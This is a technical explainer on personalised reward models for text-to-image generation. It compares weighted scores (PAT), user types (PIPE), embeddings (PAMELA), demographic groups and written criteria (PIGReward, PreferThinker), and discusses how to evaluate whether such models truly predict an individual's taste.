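PAT can also use users' choices to improve the shared scores. It alternates between fitting every user's weights with the evaluator fixed and updating the evaluator with the weights fixed. If many users' choices depend on a visual difference that the original 50 scores miss, the evaluator can learn to detect it.

Training scores and weights together is less stable than fitting weights alone. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, so users' choices can't determine the scale of either. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained both together, one or the other tended to become very large, which hurt performance until they added a penalty on the user weights. Their results also depended heavily on the starting values. Training can also mix the scores together and adjust the weights to compensate without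 changing any prediction, so a score that began as something like saturation may drift into a blend of several qualities.

### User types instead of visual qualities

*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a variant that replaces visual qualities with types of user. Each of K base types has its own reward function, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of the types' rewards. For example, someone might have a weight of 0.7 on a type that likes moody landscapes and 0.3 on one that likes bright cartoons. As in PAT, logistic regression on pairwise choices estimates the weights.

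Several of the same researchers had already learned user types for PASTA. Nabati and colleagues estimated which type best explained each set of choices, refitted each type's scoring network to those estimates, and repeated both steps. Accuracy stopped improving at around 16 types. If PIPE used 16 independent types, a new user's five choices would produce about one false match on average, compared with three for PAT's 50 scores. But a mixture of types can represent only tastes that lie between or near those types. It would be hard to describe someone who shares one type's taste for muted colour but none of its other tastes.

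PIPE's weights also serve as a user embedding that steers the generator. The resulting images won 66.2% of comparisons against those from Stable Diffusion XL and 63.2% against those from the personalised system of Dang and colleagues. These results concern generated images, so they don't show whether PIPE predicts users' choices better than PAT does.

### PAT's results on 631 users

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 people with the most choices in Pick-a-Pic's training data. They held out 50 pairs per person and trained on the rest. The table shows the accuracy of six versions with 50 scores each. An "updated" evaluator has gone through the joint training described above.

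| Weights | Evaluator | Split into G and b_u | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Original | No | 65.9% |
| Shared | Updated | No | 69.5% |
| Personal | Original | No | 74.0% |
| Personal | Original | Yes | 74.7% |
| Personal | Updated | No | 76.7% |
| Personal | Updated | Yes | 77.1% |

Personal weights account for most of the improvement. The full system beats shared weights by 7.6 percentage points. Updating the evaluator adds about 2.5 points to a personalised model, and the split adds about half a point.

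Even without the split, Bai and colleagues pulled each user's weights towards a population average they had fitted beforehand. They therefore compared two ways of pooling, with no unpooled version, so the small effect of the split doesn't mean that pooling is unimportant.

The gain mentioned earlier ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across four groups: 66 users with 11 to 20 training pairs, 55 with 21 to 30, 120 with 31 to 60, and 390 with more than 60. It didn't depend much on how many pairs a user supplied. In the group with 31 to 60 pairs, personal weights scored 77.1% and shared weights 69.3%. The split added 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 pairs and 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It added nothing for users with 11 to 20, although they should have benefited most. With so few users in the smaller groups, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

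With personal weights, accuracy rose from 75.3% with 20 scores to 77.1% with 50, then levelled off, with 77.2% at 80 and 77.1% at 100. The shared-weights version stayed between 69% and 71% however many scores it used. We would expect this difference if the added qualities matter to only some users. Accuracy may level off at fewer scores for new users, who would have fewer training pairs for fitting the extra weights than the people tested, 62% of whom had more than 60.

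Too strong a penalty also reduced accuracy. Of the values Bai and colleagues tried, γ = 0.03 gave the highest accuracy, about 77.3%, and accuracy fell steadily to about 74.7% at γ = 1, the strongest penalty. That was still about five points above shared weights, so personalisation helps even if γ isn't exactly right. But the best γ for these users may be too weak for someone who has made only five choices, and it would change if the scores were on a different scale.

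### How far to trust the gain

The 631 users are about one in seven of the people in the training data, and each had made at least 61 choices. They may have clearer tastes than casual users, or more practice at judging images. Their training choices also helped update the evaluator. The 77.1% is therefore an estimate of accuracy for enthusiasts seen during training, and accuracy for a newcomer could be lower.

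Pick-a-Pic also provides a rough estimate of how often users disagree. Most of its pairs have a label from only one user, but Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, found 12,487 training pairs that more than one user had labelled, and users disagreed on only 701 of them (5.6%). If those pairs are typical, a perfect personalised model could beat a perfect population model by at most about 5.6 points, which is less than the gain that Bai and colleagues measured. Either those pairs are unusually easy, or the shared-weights version of PAT fails to capture preferences that most users have in common. The second explanation is plausible because PickScore reached 71.9% on Pick-a-Pic's own test set, though with different users. PAT's advantage might be smaller against a stronger population model.

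Research on text gives a further reason for caution. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared and a personal part, much as PAT does, and fits them to people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. In a dataset with a median of 225 pairs per user, removing the personal part changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal part didn't help even for users with at least 200 pairs. For new users with five pairs each, it made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than the shared part alone, because it fitted noise.

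Eldagla and colleagues' method can find personal taste when the data contain it. On artificial users with known and conflicting tastes, personal weights predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights shared by all users. They also found that LoRe, an earlier personalised method with weaker regularisation, overfitted severely. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, while the population model it started from predicted 64%. Their method fitted 72.5% of the training choices and predicted 67% of new ones.

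Several things could explain why personal weights helped in PAT and not here. Taste in pictures may vary more than taste in chatbot answers. The type of model may matter too. Lee, Kweon and colleagues retrained the whole language model behind their shared scores and did find a benefit on PRISM, one of the two datasets on which Eldagla and colleagues found none. Less encouragingly, the difference may come from how the researchers split their data. Eldagla and colleagues kept all pairs from the same conversation turn together, in either training or testing. Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs and describe no such grouping, so the overlap of prompts and images described earlier could make users' choices look more predictable than they are. Repeating PAT's test with whole prompts held out would show how much this matters.

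Good predictions also don't guarantee that the weights describe the person correctly. Bai and colleagues checked this with their five artificial users, whose true weights they knew. One user had a true weight of 0.22 on PickScore and 0.11 on a measure of general beauty. After 100 choices, the fitted weights averaged 0.44 and zero respectively, yet the model predicted 88.7% of this user's new choices. This can happen when scores are correlated, because several sets of weights then give nearly the same predictions. A developer who showed users their fitted weights as a description of their taste could easily mislead them.

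### When a weighted sum fails

A weighted sum assumes that a quality is worth the same in every picture. Suppose Ines always prefers vivid landscapes and muted portraits. Her record contains 15 landscape pairs and five portrait pairs, each with a saturation difference of 1. Without a penalty, the best-fitting weight for saturation is 1.1, which predicts a 75% chance that she will choose the more vivid image, whatever the subject. Although her choices are consistent, the model is wrong about every portrait pair. It is right about every landscape pair, so its overall accuracy is still 75%.

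PAT can partly avoid this problem because its evaluator takes the prompt as well as the image as input. One of its scores could in principle be high for both vivid landscapes and muted portraits. But all users share the same 50 scores, so the evaluator is unlikely to learn this combination unless many other people have the same taste.

Chen and colleagues address the problem by letting preferences depend on the prompt. Their system learns several ways of computing a preferred direction from a prompt and represents each user as a mixture of them. To test it, they added colour filters to Pick-a-Pic images and simulated two groups of users with different colour tastes. The system correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single taste for everyone. The method can therefore separate clear-cut groups, but the test doesn't show how many real users are like Ines.

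A weighted sum also assumes that more of a liked quality is always better. Suppose that Maya's ideal saturation is 6 out of 10, so she prefers a 6 to a 3 and also a 6 to a 9. The two choices cancel out and her fitted weight is zero. Chen and colleagues also tried an ideal-point model, which rewards an image for being close to the user's preferred level of each quality. The choice of model affects steering as well as prediction, because a positive weight on saturation keeps raising the reward as colours become more garish, whereas an ideal-point reward falls once saturation passes the user's preferred level.

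More flexible models need more data. A developer could fit separate weights for five kinds of subject, but a user with 20 choices would then have only four for each. About six of 50 irrelevant qualities would match or oppose all four choices by chance, whereas almost none would match or oppose all 20. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, modelling several tastes could reduce accuracy when each user had supplied too few choices. A reasonable compromise is to extend PAT's split by one level, so that each user has general weights plus a deviation for each subject, with a stronger penalty on the deviations. Ines's dislike of vivid portraits would then affect the predictions only after she had rejected several such portraits.

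## Describing a user by embeddings, demographics or written criteria

The weighted-sum design got Ines's portraits wrong because it multiplies each user's weights by scores that are the same for everyone. A more flexible model takes a description of the user as input, along with the prompt and the image, and learns how the three interact. The description can be a learned list of numbers, a demographic group, or a written account of what the user looks for in a picture.

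### A learned vector for each user

A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents one person's taste inside a model. The numbers have no preset meanings. Training adjusts them until the model predicts that person's judgements well. Maerten and colleagues use embeddings in the PAMELA predictor, which estimates how a given user would rate an image:

1. SigLIP2, an existing image-and-text model, converts the image and its prompt into two vectors, or lists of numbers.
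2. A text encoder with 8 billion parameters converts two short descriptions into vectors. One covers the user's age, gender, education and experience of art, and the other covers the image's content, style and emotion.
3. The predictor looks up the user's embedding in a table that has one row for each person in the training data.
4. A small transformer, a network that can take account of how its inputs relate to one another, combines all these vectors.
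5. A final layer converts the result into a predicted rating.

Training keeps the two large encoders frozen and adjusts only the embedding table and the smaller networks, to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. To predict a choice between two images, a developer compares their predicted ratings.

The transformer combines the user with the image, so vivid colour can raise the predicted rating of a landscape and lower that of a portrait for one user but not for another. The model could learn Ines's taste, but only from enough ratings of both landscapes and portraits. A typical PAMELA user supplied hundreds of ratings, which few products could collect from each user.

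Maerten and colleagues also tested versions of the predictor that each left out one input. For users in the training data, leaving out the embedding lowered pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 71.2%, averaged over PAMELA and the two older datasets. The embedding helps, but the other inputs account for most of the accuracy. Some of what an embedding learns is also useless in a reward, such as how harshly a person rates. The model needs this to predict ratings well, but harshness lowers all of that person's ratings and doesn't change which image comes first.

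Embeddings are hard to inspect because a developer can't tell from a user's embedding whether it reflects a preference for muted colour or a coincidence in the user's record.

### Placing a new user among known ones

Someone who joins after training has no row in the table. Maerten and colleagues estimate one from known users who seem to have similar taste. They first compute a profile for the newcomer from k rated images:

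p = (r₁v₁ + … + r_k v_k) / (r₁ + … + r_k)

Here v₁ is SigLIP2's vector for the first image and r₁ is the newcomer's rating of it, so highly rated images count for more. Every known user has a profile of the same kind. The predictor finds the K known users whose profiles are closest to the newcomer's and averages their embeddings:

ê = w₁e₁ + … + w_K e_K, where w_n = exp(c_n/τ) / (exp(c₁/τ) + … + exp(c_K/τ))

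Here e_n is the embedding of neighbour n, and c_n is the cosine similarity between that neighbour's profile and the newcomer's. The similarity is 1 if the profiles point in the same direction. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the closest neighbours dominate. The table shows an invented example with three neighbours and embeddings of two numbers each.

| Neighbour | Similarity c | exp(c/0.1) | Weight | Embedding |
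|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 8,103 | 0.57 | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Ben | 0.85 | 4,915 | 0.35 | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Cleo | 0.70 | 1,097 | 0.08 | (−0.8, 1.0) |

The newcomer's first number is 0.57 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.4 − 0.08 × 0.8, or about 0.65, and the second is about 0.40. The predictor then uses (0.65, 0.40) in place of a learned embedding. This takes only 15 or so image encodings and some arithmetic, with no further training.

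The profile is the weak point because all ratings are positive, so even a disliked image moves the profile towards that image's vector. Suppose two people rate the same two pictures, a vivid one with vector (1, 0) and a muted one with vector (0, 1). One person rates them 70 and 50, and the other rates them 50 and 70. Their tastes are opposite, but their profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the developer first subtracted each person's average rating of 60, the similarity would be −1.

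One of Maerten and colleagues' results suggests that this happens in practice. Changing τ from 0.05 to 0.2 made almost no difference to accuracy. In the example above, halving τ to 0.05 would raise Ada's weight from 57% to 72%, so we would expect some effect on accuracy if neighbours differed much in similarity. If their similarities are nearly equal, every setting gives close to a plain average.

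An average also can't be more extreme than the people in it, so if a newcomer likes saturated colour more than any of the neighbours do, the estimated embedding will understate that preference. Training uses only the embeddings of real users, so a point halfway between two users' embeddings may not represent a taste halfway between theirs.

For new users, the predictor was more accurate without any embedding (71.9%) than with one (70.6%). Maerten and colleagues suggest that a model without embeddings relies more on demographics, which carry over to new people. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the demographics from the full model lowered accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points. Poorly estimated embeddings would also explain the result.

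A network can place people better from a short record if it is trained for that task. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, and trained a network in this way to convert a person's judgements directly into a four-number embedding. For people outside the training data, 10 to 20 judgements were usually enough to predict their other judgements better than a population model could, although the two photograph datasets needed 100. With 20 ratings of artworks, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose by 0.09.

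Short histories also cause problems for embeddings that steer a generator directly. In *Premier* (2026), generation was unstable for users with little history, so the system represents new users as combinations of well-trained embeddings. Its training also pushes different users' embeddings apart, which makes their preferences easier to distinguish.

### Conditioning on a group

A developer who knows only a new user's age or nationality can condition the reward model on a group, without needing any judgements from that user. Maerten and colleagues average the embeddings of everyone who fits a demographic profile and give the predictor both the average and the written profile. Averaging also cancels much of the noise in individual embeddings, since the error in a group average shrinks with the square root of the number of members.

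An invented example shows the benefits and limits of describing users by age. Each person has a score for saturated colour, which is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. Scores average +0.5 among younger users and −0.1 among older users, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess for a new younger user is +0.5, but 31% of younger users have negative scores. Among older users, 46% like saturated colour, although their group average is negative. If the groups are equally large, age explains only 8% of the variation between people.

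The group average is most useful as a starting point that gives way to the user's own record. Suppose that one rating reveals a person's liking for saturation with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate after n ratings is then:

estimate = (n × user's own average + 4 × group average) / (n + 4)

The group average counts as much as four ratings, because the noise variance of 4 is four times the variance within the group. If a younger user's first four ratings average −0.7, the estimate is −0.1. After 16 ratings with the same average, it is −0.46. The group average has the same role as the shared weights in PAT. A developer who keeps using it after the user has supplied many ratings is discarding information.

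Dividing users into narrow groups leaves few people in each. PAMELA's training set has 156 users, so splitting them by five age bands and four nationalities would give 20 groups of about eight. In the example, an average over eight people has a standard error of 0.35, more than half the difference between the age groups. Averaging embeddings also hides disagreement within a group. A developer could instead predict each member's rating separately to see whether a middling average reflects general indifference or a split between people who love and hate the image. This requires one run of the small transformer per member.

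Research on real ratings suggests that demographics describe individual taste poorly. Higashi found that the four-number embeddings for artworks explained more than 80% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract to figurative art, but did not encode age or sex. For faces, the embeddings were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a rater belonged to.

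Higashi also found that tastes in one artwork dataset varied most along an axis from abstract to figurative, and that 28% of people fell on the opposite side of it from the population as a whole. These people formed the tail of a continuous spread rather than a separate group that a label might have identified. The loss from averaging varies between samples, though. When 129 people, mostly from Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, their tastes differed much less, and personalisation improved predictions by only about a quarter as much.

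*On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) identifies education as the main demographic factor behind differences in aesthetic scores for both photographs and artworks. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because education can separate groups better than gender does and still leave most of the variation inside each group, as in the saturation example.

A longer questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a user's ratings of art, fashion and landscapes from that user's demographics, personality scores, interests and education. The models' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.28 with the actual ratings. A population model, trained on other people's ratings and given nothing about the user, reached 0.42. The language models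 saw no example ratings and might do better with some. Personalised models that used the same attributes plus 100 of the user's own ratings reached 0.46 to 0.47. Hayashi and colleagues credit the attributes for that improvement over the population model, but the 100 ratings could account for all of it.

### Writing out a user's criteria

PIGReward describes a user in words. Lee and colleagues built it from two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. For each of the user's past choices, the first copy, the preference reasoner, generates a reason why the user might have preferred that image. The second copy, the evaluator, takes these reasons along with a new prompt and two new images. It derives criteria suited to the user and the prompt, scores both images on each criterion, and adds up the scores to choose between the images.

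In an example from the model card by Lee and colleagues, one image scores 8 for composition, 6 for lighting and 9 for detail, a total of 23. A second image scores 6, 8 and 7, a total of 21, so the first image wins. Adding the scores gives each criterion equal weight. If the user cared three times as much about lighting as about each of the others, the totals would be 35 and 37, and the second image would win. *P-Check* (2026), which covers personalised rewards for text, addresses this by weighting each criterion by how well it separates what a user prefers from what they don't.

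Lee and colleagues trained the two copies separately. For the reasoner, they took image pairs with known choices from Pick-a-Pic and had the model write two reasons for each pair, one for the actual choice and one for the opposite. They then trained it to favour the reason for the actual choice using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of one text relative to another. For the evaluator, they had GPT-4o write complete evaluations from users' reasons and new image pairs. They discarded evaluations that picked the wrong image, used fewer than three criteria or added up the scores incorrectly, then trained the evaluator to imitate the remaining 4,000 or so.

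The table shows the accuracy of versions that left out parts of this process.

| Step-by-step evaluation | Trained reasoner | Trained evaluator | Pick-a-Pic | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | No | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45.6% | 70.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.8% | 84.9% |

The system works much better with both kinds of training. With only one, it does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic. But even the full system scores only about two points higher there than a simpler method, in which Lee and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B a user's past images directly. The simpler method scored 61.5% on Pick-a-Pic and 54.7% on PIGBench, whose images differ more in style and content, so written criteria may help most when the images in a pair differ in ways that are easy to put into words.

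Putting a user's past choices into words also loses information. The evaluator receives the reasons but not the past images, so it can't recover anything the reasoner left out. More choices reduce this problem, and accuracy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the record from one past choice to eight.

PreferThinker uses a more rigid description. From a user's liked and disliked images, it writes one profile of likes and another of dislikes, each covering the five visual elements that define its simulated users, such as art style and colour. It then scores each new image from 1 to 5 on every element, giving 4 or 5 for a match with the likes and 1 or 2 for a match with the dislikes, and picks the image with the higher total. The fixed list makes users easy to compare, but it leaves out composition and subject, which may be what a user cares about most. Xu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge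 that the list omits subject matter and personal background. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, make a similar criticism of reward models for text that reduce varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles.

PreferThinker's training also has two stages. Xu, Zhou and colleagues first trained it to imitate 60,000 evaluations written by Claude 3.7. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours those that earn more reward. They rewarded answers for using the correct format, making the correct choice and giving an accurate profile. To judge the profile, they compared its wording with that of the simulated user's true profile, and compared images generated from the two.

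### Whether the reasons are the user's own

PIGReward can produce a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with why the user chose an image. Suppose Maya picks a misty lake over a sunny beach because it reminds her of a family holiday. The reasoner might write that she prefers soft light and muted colour, but a single choice can't distinguish that from a love of lakes or a dislike of crowds. If she later chose a sunny lake over a misty street, that would count against the soft-light explanation. But the reasoner writes about each pair separately, so it would not correct the first reason.

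The training does little to prevent such inventions. The reasoner wrote explanations for both actual and reversed choices, which shows how easily it can justify either. Training then favoured the explanations of actual choices, but the pairs came from a general preference dataset, so the reasoner may have learned to justify the choices most people would make. GPT-4o's evaluations had to reach the correct verdict, but an evaluation based on irrelevant criteria would still reach it about half the time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 both the user's profile and the correct answer before it wrote anything for PreferThinker.

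Some choices have no stable reason behind them. When Hayashi and colleagues showed people the same pictures twice, the correlation between their first and second ratings was only 0.57 to 0.59. A user's record will therefore include choices they wouldn't repeat, and the reasoner will explain those as fluently as the rest. The reasoner is then learning noise, just as fitted weights can pick up false patterns, but a written reason looks more trustworthy than a number.

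Some evidence suggests that the reasons contain useful information. PIGReward's accuracy rises with the number of reasons, and training the reasoner greatly improved accuracy on PIGBench. But reasons can predict a user's choice without being the user's own, and general statements about good composition could also raise accuracy. Giving the evaluator another user's reasons would help to test how personal they are. If accuracy barely fell, the reasons would contain little about the individual. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing PIGReward's reasons with those that users gave themselves. The short critiques that some PASTA raters wrote would allow a small comparison.

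PreferThinker provides more direct evidence, because its simulated users have known profiles. For simulated users who had several tastes and whose profiles were outside the training data, adding reinforcement learning without the profile reward raised verdict accuracy from 81.6% to 89.2%, but the accuracy of the written profiles stayed at about 74%. Adding the profile reward raised profile accuracy to 80.7% and verdict accuracy to 92.8%. Training can therefore improve an explanation by rewarding it directly, but real users have no known profile to check it against.

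The written reasoning seems to have little effect on PreferThinker's verdicts. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues had the model answer without writing anything first, its average accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.2% on simulated users and from 65.7% to 65.2% on real users. The model sees the user's past images when it answers, so it can bypass the written profile. PIGReward's evaluator can't do this, because the written reasons are its only information about the user. Their accuracy therefore matters more, since a false reason can change the verdict and correcting it could improve the prediction.

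### Choosing a description

The published tests use different people and different images, so they can't show which design is most accurate, but they give a rough idea of what each design needs.

| Description | What a new user supplies | Computing cost | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | A few demographic details | Low | The group label |
| Embedding from similar users | About 15 ratings | Low | Almost nothing |
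| Weights over shared scores | From about 11 choices | Low | Weights that may not match their taste |
| Written criteria | About five to eight choices | High | Reasons that may be invented |

A population model is the safest default when a user has made no judgements. A group average is worth using only if it predicts that group's choices better than the population model does, and the user's own judgements should soon outweigh it. From about ten choices, personal weights are a good default because they take little compute to fit and update. An embedding makes more sense for a service that already has hundreds of ratings from each regular user and whose operators expect tastes to depend on the subject. New users of that service would probably do better with a network like Higashi's than with an average of their neighbours.

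Written criteria suit people with very short histories, or products that have to explain their choices. But Bai and colleagues warn that profiles written by vision-language models may be inaccurate when a user's history is short, long or mixed. Ryu and colleagues object that these models are expensive to run and that the results depend on how the profile is worded.

The computation needed grows with the number of candidate images. Methods that use weights or embeddings score each image individually, so finding the best of 20 takes 20 quick calculations. PIGReward compares two images at a time, so it needs 19 comparisons and writes an evaluation for each. In tests by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, PreferThinker took 0.8 seconds per comparison without written reasoning, and GPT-4o took 12.9 seconds. At those speeds, 19 comparisons would take PreferThinker about 15 seconds and GPT-4o about four minutes.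 Training PreferThinker took about 600 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, but a developer only has to train it once for all users.

A developer who needs both speed and explanations could score images with personal weights and use a vision-language model only occasionally, to draft a short list of the user's apparent likes and dislikes. The user could then delete wrong entries and add missing ones. If the user deletes "prefers muted colours", the developer learns something that several more choices between images might not have revealed.

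## Testing whether the model predicts the person

Any description of a user that a developer chooses has to improve predictions of that user's held-out choices. High accuracy alone doesn't show this, because nearly everyone likes many of the same things.

### A test procedure

1. Hold out images. Fit the model to some of a user's choices and test it on others, with no image or prompt on both sides of the split. Include unfamiliar kinds of picture, because taste doesn't always carry over. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, people ranked landscape paintings and landscape photographs with matching content. On a scale from 0 (as different as possible) to 4 (identical), the similarity of the two rankings averaged about 2.

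2. Hold out users. Leave some people out of training, show the model a few of their choices, and have it predict the rest. Use one group of new users to choose settings and another to measure accuracy.

3. Compare the model with a strong population model. The fairest comparison is the same model, trained on the same data, without any information about the user. A population model from elsewhere may do worse simply because it learned from different images.

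4. Test on diverging pairs, with equal numbers of users on each side.

If a test doesn't pair users who disagree about the same images, a model can do well by following the majority. Suppose 15 people judge images A and B, and 10 of them prefer A. A population model can be right for at most 67% of them, by picking A. A personalised model that picks A for everyone also scores 67%, although it has learned nothing about the five who disagree. If the test instead includes only one user from each side, a model that ignores the user scores exactly 50%. A score reliably above 50% across many such pairs has to come from information about the users.

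The method of averaging also affects the result. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) warns that researchers can inflate correlations pooled across users by shifting each user's predictions up or down, without using the images. Suppose Maya rates three images 30, 40 and 50, and Tom rates three images 70, 80 and 90. A model that predicts 40 for all of Maya's images and 80 for all of Tom's has a pooled correlation of 0.93 with their ratings, but it doesn't predict which images either of them prefers. Measuring accuracy for each user and then averaging avoids this problem.

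The margin of error should depend mainly on the number of users. A person who rates 91 images supplies 4,095 pairs, but they all reflect one person's taste and the same 91 ratings.

Human guesses are a weak baseline. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), five AI and five human predictors ranked sets of nine images by each participant's predicted preference. For each of five sets, the 30 participants picked the three rankings closest to their own ratings. Every AI predictor scored higher than every human one.

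### How often people agree with themselves

No model can predict a user's choices perfectly if the user would choose differently on another day. When Hayashi and colleagues' participants rated the same picture twice, their two ratings had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.59, which is fairly typical. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, 25 people watched 30 short films twice and rated their enjoyment from moment to moment. The correlation between viewings averaged 0.65 for dance and 0.69 for landscapes.

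There is little evidence on how consistently people judge generated images. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) repeated three comparisons for each of three evaluators, who gave the same answer eight times out of nine. With so few repeats, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one representative of a disability community rated some images a second time, and the ratings were reasonably coherent but varied somewhat. Neither study asked people which images they liked, and people may be more or less consistent when they judge that.

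A repeat test gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a user repeats a fraction c of their choices and doesn't remember the first answers. A perfect model's accuracy then lies between c and (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2. It is at the lower end if the user is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the others, and at the upper end if the user is equally uncertain about every pair. If a user repeats 80% of their choices, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%.

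A similar calculation works for ratings. If a model's scores and a user's ratings follow bell curves with correlation ρ, then:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians

At a retest correlation of 0.58, a perfect model of the user would correlate at √0.58, or 0.76, with any one set of ratings. Its pairwise accuracy would be about 78%.

The same method gives a ceiling for population models. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the correlation between two people's beauty ratings averaged 0.40, so a perfect population model would correlate at √0.40, or 0.63, with one person's ratings. Together, the two figures imply that 40% of the variation in a person's ratings is shared with other people, 18% is stable personal taste, and 42% is noise. The table shows what perfect models could achieve under these assumptions.

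| What the model knows perfectly | Ordinary pairs | Diverging pairs, one user on each side |
|---|---|---|
| What people like on average | 72% | 50% |
| What this user likes | 78% | 63% |

The two correlations come from different people and images, so the table is only a rough guide. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* measured both correlations in the same people and found a similar gap for judgements of dominance, 0.62 within a person and 0.37 between people.

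On these figures, personalisation could add only about six points on ordinary pairs, even with perfect models. Diverging pairs have a low ceiling because noise causes many of the disagreements. Two people with the same taste will sometimes rank two images differently because one of them is distracted.

### What PAMELA's results show

Maerten and colleagues tested the PAMELA predictor on 27 unseen users, each represented by 15 ratings. It predicted 66.3% of their pairwise preferences, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Guessing would score 50%, so HPSv3 achieved nearly nine tenths of PAMELA's improvement over chance without any information about the users. Most of PAMELA's accuracy therefore reflects general image quality. Comparing PAMELA only with the older ImageReward, which scored 59.8%, would have made the benefit of personalisation look more than three times as large.

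The two-point gain is also uncertain. Maerten and colleagues reported results for 11 combinations of the number of rated images and the number of similar users. The 66.3% comes from the combination that did best on the test users. Three of the others scored below HPSv3, and the average was 65.0%. Choosing the combination on a separate group of 16 unseen users, which was available, would have given a fairer estimate. With only 27 test users, chance could also account for much of the gain. If the benefit typically varied by five points from user to user, the standard error would be about one point.

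It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the 15 ratings. When Maerten and colleagues removed the information about users, the predictor ranked images by their average rating about as well as HPSv3 did (68.0% against 67.7%), so better knowledge of general quality probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The ratings may not explain it either, because in other tests the predictor did better for new users when it had no estimated embedding. The remaining possible explanation is demographics. Maerten and colleagues didn't test a version on individual users that left out both the embedding and the demographics, which would show the total benefit of knowing about the user.

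The diverging pairs give the most direct evidence of personal taste. The predictor was right on 55.2% of them for unseen users and 61.4% for seen users. Maerten and colleagues compared both figures with 50%. That baseline is probably fair for the unseen users because each image had fewer than three ratings from them on average, so most diverging pairs would have had one user preferring each image. The 55.2% is therefore modest but real evidence of personalisation, and it is a better result when compared with a ceiling of about 63% instead of 100%.

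The result for seen users is harder to interpret. They gave each image about 11 ratings, so they could have split two to one or three to one on some pairs, and a population model could beat 50% by predicting the majority preference. HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs would show how much this matters. We would still expect better results for seen users, because the model learned their embeddings directly.

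### Near-ties

PAMELA's test counts a slider rating of 71 against 70 as a preference, although such small differences are often noise. If a user's rating of the same image typically varies by 10 points from day to day, they will rate an image they like 5 points more than another higher only 64% of the time. With a 20-point difference, they will do so 92% of the time.

Maerten and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than a threshold and then raised the threshold. When it reached the distance between neighbouring labels on the slider, such as "fair" and "good", the predictor's accuracy was nearly 80%. Its accuracy on clear preferences is therefore much higher than 66.3%.

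The higher figure is not evidence of more personalisation, though, because HPSv3 improved almost as much and its gap to the PAMELA predictor widened only slightly. Large differences in rating often mean that one image is simply worse, which a population model can detect. *EZCAM* (2026), a paper on automated camera movement, shows how accurate a score can be without personal information. It asked 37 people to compare camera frames and gave each frame a composition score that was the same for everyone. When people expressed a preference, their choice matched the score 79% of the time for moderate differences in score and 93% to 97% of the time for larger ones.

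A developer should report accuracy with and without near-ties, and also remove near-ties from the diverging pairs. If one user rates image A 80 and image B 40, and another rates A 40 and B 80, their disagreement is a much better test of personal taste than one where each user prefers a different image by a single point.

### What PIGReward's results show

Lee and colleagues found that PIGReward scored higher than every baseline on all four datasets. The table gives their results with ties included. "History" means examples of the user's past preferences.

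| Dataset | PIGReward | Best baseline without history | Best baseline with history | Lowest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| PIP | 77.8% | 51.7% | 76.2% | 25.6% |
| PASTA | 75.4% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 50.1% |
| PIGBench | 84.9% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 35.9% |

These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. The model card lists it as a paper at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference, but gives no updated results.

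PIGReward's advantage is largest on PIGBench, but the test was small. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/53 or 1/106, which suggests that the test had 53 or 106 pairs. PIGReward's 84.9% would then be 45 out of 53, with a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 92%, or 90 out of 106, with an interval of 77% to 90%. Its lead over the best baseline is 17 points, but if we treat the two scores as independent, the true lead could be from 1 to 33 points with 53 pairs, or from 6 to 28 with 106. So PIGReward is probably better on this dataset, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. PIGBench has 75 users, so either count gives fewer than two test pairs per user on average, too few to show which users PIGReward serves well.

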